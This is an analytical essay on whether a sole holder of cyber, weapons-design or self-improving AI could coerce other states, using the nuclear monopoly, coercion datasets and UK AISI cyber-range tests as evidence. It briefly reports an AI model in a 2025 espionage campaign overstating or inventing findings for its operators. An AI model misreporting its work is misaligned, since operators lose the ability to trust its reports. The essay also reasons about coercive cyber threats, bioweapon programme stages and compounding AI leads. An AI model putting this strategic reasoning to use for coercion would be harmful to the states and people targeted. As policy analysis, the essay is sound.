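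In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside its occupation zone. The American atomic monopoly had not deterred it from starting the most serious confrontation of the period. Truman sent B-29s to Britain in July, and newspapers took them for atomic bombers, though none had been modified to carry atomic bombs. That month he also decided to leave the bombs in civilian custody, against the wishes of the armed forces, and told his advisers that the bomb was a weapon for killing women and children, not a military one. An airlift of food and coal saved the city. The Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949, having gained little more than another meeting of foreign ministers. The bombers may have helped to deter them from shooting at the transport planes, but the United States did not use the bomb to compel them to reopen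 the roads.

### Attempts and results

Gar Alperovitz made the classic case for the bomb's importance in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965). He argued that Truman delayed meeting Stalin at Potsdam until the weapon was nearly ready, that a wish to impress Moscow strongly influenced the decision to use it on Japan, and that having it hardened American policy in eastern Europe. David Holloway, who drew on Soviet sources in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concluded that Stalin worried more about atomic intimidation than about imminent atomic war, and that he thought the best response was to look unimpressed. Holloway judged that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but that it also made Soviet negotiators less willing to compromise, because compromise might look like weakness. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), likewise found that the Americans got remarkably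 little political advantage from the monopoly.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Alperovitz mostly asks what American leaders hoped to gain, while Holloway and Gaddis ask what they got. Both accounts fit Byrnes, who, roughly speaking, went to London expecting the bomb to help him and came home with nothing. The harder disagreement is over things the Soviets did not do. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, Truman refused, and Stalin called off the landing. If the bomb explains that decision, or the caution Holloway describes, then the monopoly was a valuable deterrent, but it still would not have given the United States much power to force the Soviets to act.

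Washington also demanded little under threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in late 1948 that the United States might threaten the Soviet Union with immediate war to force it to give up nuclear weapons, but no American government issued that ultimatum. Perhaps American leaders saw that it would fail, given their few bombs and the size of the Soviet army, in which case their restraint is evidence that a monopoly can be weak. Or perhaps they could have extracted more but had scruples, in which case their restraint reflects the character of Truman and his advisers more than the limits of a monopoly, and a less scrupulous holder might gain more. Both explanations seem partly true, so four years of one country's conduct cannot settle how much coercive power a monopoly confers.

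### Counting threats

The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann studied a larger sample in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion. The sample covers 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which one or more states demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. Because some threats came from several states at once, the 210 occasions yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

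Threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, and threats by other challengers 32%. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none, the rate was 16%, against 33% in all other cases. These figures might mislead if nuclear states tended to pick harder disputes, so Sechser and Fuhrmann also used a statistical model to control for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes, the history of conflict between the two states and any shows of force. The predicted chance of success was 41% for a non-nuclear challenger and 29% for a nuclear one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Measuring the nuclear balance in other ways, such as by the number of warheads or the ratio between the two sides, made no difference. Neither did defining success more loosely, even when it included cases where the target met any of the demands and the fighting killed fewer than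 100 of its people.

Their explanation is that a nuclear weapon is a poor tool for getting what coercers usually want. It cannot take a city intact or free a hostage. Using it would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies, and the coercer's own survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that the coercer would accept those consequences. In the model of concession, *H* is enormous but *p* is close to zero. North Korea refused to release an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968, and Iran refused to release the staff of the American embassy in 1979, though giving in would have done either country little material harm.

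Only ten of the nuclear-armed challengers' 49 threats succeeded, and those ten came from just seven crises because several were joint threats. If we treat the 49 threats as independent trials, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 34%. That range nearly rules out a large nuclear advantage in the threats that states actually made, but a small advantage or a small handicap remains possible.

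Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He treated a nuclear crisis as a contest in risk-taking, in which the state with the larger arsenal can push further before giving way because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. In a data set of 52 pairs of opposing states, he found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional strength and for how states select themselves into crises. An earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) bears more directly on monopoly, because it included crises in which only one side had nuclear weapons. They found that the nuclear-armed side was more likely to prevail in those crises, and that the advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had nuclear weapons.

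| Study | Cases | Who is included | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 threats, 242 pairs | States that demand a change and threaten force, nuclear or not | Target meets all demands and challenger uses no force | No nuclear advantage |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises | At least one nuclear-armed state | Prevailing in the crisis | Advantage over a non-nuclear opponent |
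| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises | Nuclear-armed states on both sides | Winning the crisis | Advantage for the larger arsenal |

The studies differ because they count different things. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior project, a catalogue of crises. According to *Standoffs*, about 85% of those crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964 Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The catalogue records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets. A country may also win a crisis by force rather than by threat. Many studies count the Gulf War of 1991 as a success for the American-led coalition, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count the ultimatum that preceded it as a failure, because Iraq ignored it and the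 coalition had to fight.

In a post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, Kroenig replied that the crisis data have remained reliable over time and that his result also holds in a sample of all states. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reworked Kroenig's analysis and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the cases. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that findings will vary in this way because nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so a study's answer depends on which kinds it includes. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects to treating the crises as interchangeable data points, arguing that personalities and accidents decided them. It holds that leaders who had superiority found it irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure.

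None of this quite tests the American monopoly. Among threats by nuclear-armed states, *Standoffs* lists no American one before 1961. Japan is missing because the list leaves out demands between states already at war, and Iran presumably because no documented demand came with a threat of force. Kroenig's 52 pairs exclude the monopoly period by design, because the Soviet Union had no bomb then. In these studies, the cases of a nuclear advantage over a target without nuclear weapons are mostly ones like Britain against Argentina in 1982, when several other countries also had the bomb.

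Many of the threats they count were also non-nuclear. Reiter, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, compares them to a traffic officer's directions, which drivers follow without regard to the gun in her holster, and notes that the 2017 book rests on only 19 overt nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, applied a stricter test, counting only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten such threats since 1945 and judged three plausible successes: the American threats to Japan after Hiroshima and over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Ordinary military threats succeed at about the same rate. They classed Berlin in 1948 as deterrence and left it out, so the threat to Japan is the only one on their list from the monopoly years.

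### Threats nobody had to make

A target that expects a threat may give way before anyone makes it, so its concession is never counted as a successful threat. Suppose a state has disputes with 100 neighbours. Without nuclear weapons, it threatens all of them and 32 yield. Once it has the bomb, the 40 most nervous neighbours settle without being threatened. It threatens the 60 more stubborn ones, and 12 yield. The measured success rate of its threats falls from 32% to 20%, the same figures Sechser and Fuhrmann report, even though the number of neighbours who give way rises from 32 to 52.

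Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this possibility with a further model, which estimates jointly whether a state will make a threat and whether the threat will work, and reached the same conclusion. They also found no sign that nuclear states reserve their threats for the hardest cases, since 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other states'. These checks make the benign explanation of the low success rate less likely. But a model fitted to recorded threats can only infer how many silent concessions there were, and Kroenig's correction for selection into crises has the same weakness.

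Downes and Glaser doubt that there were many silent concessions. A target that trusts the taboo on using nuclear weapons would not expect a nuclear threat over a small or middling matter, so any silent concessions would be large, and somebody would have noticed them. A target also has a reason to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the target can usually still give in. This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, but it depends on the weapon being too terrible for ordinary disputes. A holder that could do limited harm, or withhold something, might win many small concessions that nobody noticed. Downes and Glaser also discuss a claim that merely acquiring the bomb wins a state concessions, and point out that in three of the four cases offered for it, the concessions came from allies. Those three cases don't support the claim that the bomb helps a state coerce its enemies,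 but they suggest that an AI monopolist might win concessions from its allies.

A nuclear state can also gain without making a demand, and counts of compellent threats miss such gains. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* points out that a state can take what it wants and rely on its weapons to deter anyone from reversing the result, as Russia did in Ukraine.

### An international owner for the dangerous part

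Early in 1946 the American government considered giving up the monopoly. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department appointed a board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and guided largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The board's Acheson–Lilienthal Report rejected reliance on inspection because a country that ran its own uranium mines and plants would have the material for bombs and a permanent motive to cheat, and inspectors would have to detect how it intended to use the material.

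The consultants therefore classed three activities as dangerous: supplying the raw materials, producing plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity, and making these into weapons. An Atomic Development Authority would own and run all three, beginning with the mines. Nations could keep the safe activities, such as medical isotopes, research reactors and power stations that used material treated to make it hard to turn into bombs. If anyone else owned or ran a mine or enrichment plant, that would itself be a violation, so inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions. The charter was narrow in the sense used here, and it covered possession as well as use.

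To guard against a country seizing the authority's plants, the consultants proposed spreading the plants and stocks of material among many countries. If ten equal plants were spread evenly across five countries rather than built in one, a government that seized those on its territory would have a fifth of the world's production rather than all of it. The other four countries would still have the rest, and everyone would know what had happened. The seizing country would need time to turn its material into bombs, and the others could use that time to arm themselves or to stop it. Because this protection did not depend on the authority's good faith or on any government's promise, it is an early example of a foreclosure guarantee.

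Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. In the version he announced on 14 June 1946, violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, on the grounds that it had to know more than anyone else to judge which activities were dangerous. Making those judgments would give the authority some say in the limits of its own narrow charter.

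The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards. It declined to endorse Baruch's plan in December 1946, and talks continued without result until 1948. It objected publicly that the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations and would dominate the authority as well. This concern was reasonable, since without the veto the Soviets could expect to lose most votes. Stalin also did not want inspectors moving freely about his country, and he was already building a bomb. Some historians, including Melvyn Leffler, doubt that Washington meant the plan as a serious offer, and Lilienthal and Acheson had opposed Baruch's changes.

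The Soviets faced an acute problem of assurance. They would have to stop their own bomb project and open their territory at once, and in return the Americans would disarm later, when the United States judged it safe. If the United States then found a reason not to disarm, the Soviet Union would be worse off than before. Spreading the plants across countries did not solve this problem, because it protected members against a country that seized a plant but not against a majority that lawfully controlled the authority and used it against a minority.

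### Which limits would bind a holder of AI

Most AI capabilities would have no close equivalent to the shortage of bombs. Each bomb needed its own core and crew, but a developer that has trained one model can copy the weights at almost no cost and run as many copies as its computers will hold. A cyber model also doesn't need modified bombers to deliver it, as the bombs did. Weapons design is closer to the situation in 1946, because someone still has to make and deliver whatever the model designs.

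The same ease of copying weakens Oppenheimer's solution. A government that seized a fifth of an AI authority's data centres would get a fifth of its computing power, but it would get all of the model's capabilities if the weights were stored there in usable form. Spreading the data centres across countries would still stop any one country from becoming the sole holder by seizure, because the others would have copies too, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

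Even with the bomb, the United States could not remove the counter-threat posed by the Soviet army. Russia and China now have nuclear weapons, which are a stronger deterrent than that army was. A country with exclusive control of the most dangerous AI would therefore probably find them at least as hard to coerce as Truman found Stalin, unless its AI somehow gave it a defence against nuclear weapons. Most countries have no comparable way to retaliate, but small countries without nuclear weapons have often defied nuclear states because they did not believe the bomb would be used over hostages or a small piece of territory.

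That disbelief, and the reluctance behind it, probably mattered more to American leverage than the number of bombs. How far similar disbelief would protect an AI holder's targets depends on the capability. Targets would doubt a threat to release an engineered plague almost as much, because a plague is indiscriminate and would horrify the holder's own citizens. They would have much less reason to doubt a threat to cut one city's power for an evening, and hardly any to doubt a threat to suspend a subscription. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that a monopoly on a means of mass killing yields little on everyday matters, but weak evidence about a monopoly on anything milder.

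Japan makes the historical record less reassuring. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, distinguish crises in which the target knew what it might face and could have backed out from those in which the threat came as a surprise. In the first kind, the nuclear balance does not predict who will yield, because the targets most likely to yield have already backed out. A large nuclear advantage should help when the threat is a surprise, as it was for Japan, although Japan was also losing the war by then. An AI developer that revealed an unsuspected capability during a dispute would have the same advantage for a while.

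The American monopoly was also short. Stalin could refuse American demands and expect to have his own bomb within a few years, and partly thanks to his spies, he had one after four years. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to make lasting concessions to a temporary threat. In late 2026 the leading AI developers were at most months apart, which suggests that a monopoly arising from competition alone would be even shorter. A treaty forbidding everyone else to catch up would remove this time limit, but the Soviet Union refused to sign one in 1946.

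## What could a sole holder of cyber or weapons-design AI threaten?

Cyber attacks range from closing a government website for a day to blacking out a city, so a cyber model might let its holder make the milder, more believable threats that Truman could not make with the atomic bomb. Weapons-design AI seems more like the bomb, in that its threats would be more extreme and harder to believe. The leverage a sole holder would get from either depends on how much harm the holder could do, whether the victim would see the harm and know who caused it, and how often the holder could repeat it.

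### Tests on simulated networks

The best public evidence on cyber capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds "ranges", simulated networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished twice as often. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026)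 reported the first count, 2 of 10 runs, and a later count was 3 of 10.

| Range | Reported | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
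| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the systems that run physical machinery, so it is more relevant to threats against power or transport. No model had finished it before. The improvement came from a checkpoint rather than a new product, which suggests that a holder could become more dangerous without announcing anything.

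Both of these ranges were easier to attack than a well-run real network because they had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed; an unrelated fault cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2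 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off, and a set-up error let the models start further inside the network than it intended. The range had automated protection but no security team responding to intrusions, and some standard defences were off for technical reasons. It was also small, with no real users or cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest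 models could break into some British company networks on their own. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, ran a separate test using challenges based on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker who takes over a network may still do only limited harm with it. In December 2015 a cyber attack on Ukrainian electricity companies, which Ukraine blamed on Russia, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 also did limited harm. Canada closed its online system for export permits for a few days, the UK's welfare department took some services offline, and the European Commission needed about four weeks to restore most of the applications it had shut down, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*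 (2026). An attack on many systems at once could be far worse, and a holder that can run thousands of copies of a model is better placed to attempt one. Still, a typical cyber attack causes days of disruption, and a threat of that much harm roughly fits a demand about a tariff.

### What states have gained from cyber attacks

States have won few concessions with cyber attacks, which is evidence against the idea that such attacks are well suited to modest demands. Borghard and Lonergan (2017) conclude in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* that cyber power has limited value for coercion on its own, and more when a state combines it with other kinds of pressure.

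The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that only 11 of 192 cyber episodes between rival states from 2000 to 2014 (5.7%) led to an observable concession. *Cyber Strategy*, Comment Central's review of the book that contains this figure, calls the claim misleading. One good reason to be careful with it is that many cyber operations don't try to coerce anyone. A later version of the dataset has 272 major operations from 2000 to 2016, of which 148 were espionage, 89 disrupted something, and 35 damaged or disabled a system. Spies usually hope the victim will notice nothing, so an espionage operation that wins no concession has not failed. If espionage made up the same share of the 192 episodes and produced none of the concessions, about one in eight of the remaining episodes led to a concession.

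That is well below the 32% that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for non-nuclear military threats, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, which The IT Law Wiki's *Cyber Compellence* summarises, found that concessions usually followed American operations, often ones that degraded something. The United States could also impose sanctions or go to war, so it is unclear how much of the pressure came from the cyber operations.

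A Cato Institute analysis of data up to 2016 also found that cyber attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) examined wars, including the one in Ukraine, and found little evidence that cyber attacks had changed the fighting. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) extended the records to 2020 and again found a tendency to exaggerate. But none of these states had a monopoly. Their rivals had cyber forces too, and human experts had to find every flaw and plan every intrusion, so the record is better evidence of the obstacles to cyber coercion than of how well a sole holder with a much better tool would overcome them.

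Criminals have already overcome several of those obstacles. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's data, or threaten to publish it, and demand payment. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, paid about $4.4 million after an attack led it to shut down its pipeline. Ransomware often works because the price is small compared with the harm, the harm continues until the victim pays, and the gang wants a reputation for restoring data so that the next victim will pay too. The gang can also collect the money anonymously. A government that wants a tariff repealed has to reveal at least roughly who it is, which exposes it to retaliation that a gang can avoid.

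Sharp (2017) uses North Korea's apparent attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 to examine whether a cyber operation can persuade an adversary to comply. The hackers published stolen company data, destroyed computer files and demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the North Korean leader. After a message threatening violence at cinemas, the large chains dropped the film and Sony cancelled its general release. Within days, however, Sony released it online and in several hundred smaller cinemas. The hackers had won a partial and temporary concession from a film company, with help from a threat of physical violence.

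### Proving the threat without losing it

Cyber weapons are harder to threaten with than nuclear weapons, because proving that one works can help the target defend against it. A nuclear state can test a bomb in a desert and convince everyone that its other bombs work, without teaching anyone how to stop them. A cyber attack usually depends on a particular weakness in the target's systems. If the holder describes the weakness to prove that it can strike, the target will repair it. If the holder gives no details, the target may not believe the threat. An actual attack is convincing, but the investigation that follows will probably uncover the weakness, and other countries that use the same software will repair it too. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, relied on several Windows flaws that Microsoft did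 not know about. After researchers found Stuxnet in 2010, Microsoft fixed all of them within months.

Repairs take time and some owners never make them, so a known weakness can remain useful for years against careless targets. But the holder can't count on that when it threatens a power company that has just been warned. Borghard and Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, add that a state may have no suitable capability when it wants one, and that the effects are uncertain even if it does. This makes it risky to threaten an attack by a set date, because a government that threatens a blackout and causes only a minor disruption will find it harder to make its next threat credible.

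The target must also know who is responsible. If a country refuses a demand and its ports stop working a week later, it will feel pressure to give in only if it connects the two events. But the more clearly the holder claims the attack, the easier it makes retaliation. The general rise in attacks makes the connection harder to see. The NCSC has reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and the British government has not said who attacked its welfare department, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Canada has not identified its attackers either. A holder's punishment could therefore pass for ordinary crime. Exclusive control would ease this problem if nobody else could have carried out the attack, because there would be only one suspect. But the NCSC says the recent attackers used old weaknesses and had no abilities beyond those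 of ordinary hackers, though they worked faster, more persistently and at a lower cost. If a holder used the same methods, many others would also be suspects.

Assurance is harder still, because a country that has conceded has no good way to check that the holder has left its networks without keeping a way back in. Access for spying can look much like access for sabotage, so even a holder that keeps its promise may seem to be preparing another attack. The target may also be attacked by somebody else soon after it complies and conclude that complying did not help. In the model of concession, these doubts raise *r*, the chance of harm after complying.

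### A holder that keeps finding flaws

Human attackers have tended to treat unknown flaws as scarce, because each one can take months of expert work to find and may be useless after its first use. A capable AI model can keep finding new ones. If the next route into a network costs $168 and takes 15 hours to find, as on Zero Energy, the model's holder can give up one attack to prove that it will have others. The victim repairs the weakness it has seen but knows that the threat remains.

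A sole holder might not have to reveal any attack to make its threat credible. Foreign ministries can learn from AISI's published results what GPT-6.2 Astra can do on a hardened network, but the results do not identify a weakness in any particular country's systems. Much like a bomb test in the desert, they demonstrate a capability without using it against anyone, though AISI publishes them to warn defenders. A sole holder could invite observers to a similar test on a network the observers had designed. This would be more convincing than a boast, and the holder would give up very little.

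A steady supply of new attacks also makes up for the unreliability of each one. Suppose that each attempt to disable a well-defended power company has a 20% chance of success. A single attempt makes a poor threat, but with ten independent attempts before the holder's deadline, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The true figure would be lower, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make later ones less likely to work. The holder could reduce that problem by spreading its attempts over many companies, if it did not mind which ones it disabled.

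So losing an attack once it has been shown limits a holder with a very good model less than it limited the states in the dataset. Other limits remain. Finding a flaw in a common program does not give the holder control of a particular railway, and unknown flaws account for only a small, though growing, fraction of operations in cyberspace, according to a War on the Rocks article that argues for using them to coerce. The models also still make mistakes. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in 2025 in which an Anthropic model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The campaign achieved only a small number of successful intrusions, and the model overstated or invented some findings, so its operators had to check them. A spy can tolerate such errors better than a coercer, who has announced in advance what will happen. Finally,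 finding more flaws does not solve the problem of assurance and probably makes it worse, because a target that has repaired every flaw it knows about will still expect the holder to find another way in.

An exclusive cyber model would therefore let its holder make repeated, limited threats, backed by better evidence than earlier cyber powers could offer. But the holder's lead might not last. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was publicly known within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement.

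### From a design to a weapon

A weapons-design model produces only a design. Someone still has to obtain materials, build or borrow a factory, make the agent in quantity, test it and deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that past programmes struggled because much of the necessary skill was tacit, learned by working together and hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories. It killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempted biological attacks killed nobody.

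Modest practical help throughout a weapons programme can be more dangerous than a perfect design. As a rough illustration, if a programme must succeed at five stages (design, production, stabilisation, testing and delivery) and has a 50% chance at each, its overall chance of success is about 3%. If AI makes only the design stage certain, the overall chance rises to 6%. If AI instead raises the chance at every stage to 70%, the overall chance rises to 17%. Researchers have therefore started to test whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work.

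The largest such test is a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together simulated the work of producing a virus. Some could use the AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core of the workflow, which 5.2% of the AI group (four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (five people) did. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 included the possibility that AI had no effect or even made success less likely.

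This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices as capable as virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no benefit, because nine successes are too few to measure a moderate effect on the main outcome. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI having nearly doubled the success rate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Official and company assessments have found more cause for concern, partly because they measure different things. In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI systems were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. A knowledge test measures what a model can explain,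 which may be much more than a novice can do in a laboratory. In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the models' abilities and risks) said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was judging help to capable organisations, whereas the trial counted what beginners finished in a laboratory, so both could easily be right.

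The developer's judgement is the more relevant of the two to the question of leverage, because a sole holder is unlikely to be a novice. A state with a chemical industry and a military already has most of what it needs to turn a design into a usable weapon, and AI might save it years. A company or an international body would need someone else's factories, and its charter would presumably forbid it to build any. Building large factories and running tests also takes time and risks discovery, which gives other governments a chance to intervene before the holder has a weapon to threaten them with.

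### Why biological weapons make poor threats

Even a finished biological weapon has drawbacks as a means of coercion. A contagious disease may spread from the target to the holder's allies and then to the holder's own population, which makes the threat even harder to believe. The holder also cannot call off an epidemic once it has begun, so it cannot offer to end the harm if the target gives in. Because symptoms appear after a delay and resemble natural illness, the target may not realise it has been attacked. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause for more than a decade.

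Demonstrating a biological weapon is as much of a problem as demonstrating a cyber attack. A holder that reveals the agent helps the target prepare vaccines, drugs and tests, and gives others evidence that the holder has broken the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It could not openly threaten anyone with the programme because it had to deny that the programme existed. Gregory Koblentz argued in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003) that biological weapons are better for attacking than for deterring because they rely on secrecy and surprise.

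AI might remove some of these drawbacks. A holder could perhaps develop a vaccine alongside the disease and protect its own people first. That would make the threat more credible, but vaccinating a whole population against an unknown illness is difficult to hide, and the target could obtain or copy the vaccine. Non-contagious agents and chemical weapons stay closer to where the attacker puts them, which makes them easier to aim and to use in limited amounts, but also less catastrophic. A state that can threaten a city with nerve gas can usually threaten it with missiles too. A holder could also threaten to publish a dangerous design, but it could not direct the harm at the country that refused its demands.

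The holder might gain more leverage by using the same knowledge for protection. If its model could design a treatment during a natural epidemic and no rival could, it could withhold the treatment from countries that would not cooperate. The harm would be severe, the holder could end it by sending medicine, and the threat would put its own population in no added danger. But this leverage would come from withholding a medical ability that a charter confined to weapons might not mention.

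### Repeated small threats and a single large one

The two capabilities differ most in what happens after a target refuses. Suppose a cyber holder can do harm worth 5, and the target sees a 60% chance of suffering it after refusing and 20% after complying. The holder can then extract at most 0.4 × 5, or 2. If the target refuses, the holder can turn off the power for an evening, and other countries will take its next threat more seriously. The holder of a plague has no such option. If it backs down, the next target will expect it to back down again. If it goes ahead, it may kill millions and still not get the tariff cut it demanded, and the survivors will have strong reason to unite against it. Few governments would therefore believe that keeping a tariff raised the risk of a plague by even the three percentage points in the earlier charter example.

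Cyber capability is therefore more useful for threats on many subjects, while weapons-design AI mainly adds to the risk of a single enormous harm or, at most, helps deter invasion as a last resort. But the holder of cyber capability could not keep coercing the same country indefinitely. A government that has conceded twice will expect a third demand, and if its estimate of the chance of harm after complying rises from 20% to 40%, the most it will concede falls from 2 to 1. Ransomware gangs limit this problem by moving on to new victims. With nearly two hundred countries to target, the holder could do the same for some time, unless those countries shared information and resisted together.

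## Would AI that improves AI escape the limits on other weapons?

The atomic bomb was too destructive to back small demands, and victims of AI cyberattacks can repair their systems. Critics of a confined monopoly think AI that improves AI is different because it produces other capabilities. A holder that found its cyber threats too weak could have its models develop stronger cyberweapons or work on missile defence, medicine or anything else it lacked, so the limits of any particular weapon might be temporary.

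A narrow charter is also harder to write for this capability. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report could list three dangerous activities because a uranium mine produces uranium and little else. A laboratory whose models design their successors gets models that are better at most mental work, including hacking, biology and chip design, whether or not the charter mentions those subjects. Enforcement would widen the charter further. To stop everyone else from automating AI research, the holder would have to know who owns large numbers of chips and what they run on them, so it would end up inspecting much of the software industry. A charter for AI that improves AI may therefore cover nearly every other capability in practice. It could still forbid the holder to use its models for anything off the list, but the holder would have the capabilities if that rule failed.

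### How a lead compounds

Suppose two developers improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 2^6, or 64.

| Capability doubles every | Factor for a six-month lead | Factor for a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 1.4 |
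| 2 months | 8 | 2 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4 |

As long as both developers' capabilities keep doubling at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. That factor grows when the leader's models start to speed up its research before the follower's do. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each developer's capability doubles every four months until its models can do most of its research, then every month after that. The leader is 2.8 times ahead when it reaches that point, about 13 times ahead three months later, and 64 times ahead after six months, when the follower reaches the same point. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the belief that a developer with even a small lead at this stage could make it insurmountable the "dominance doctrine".

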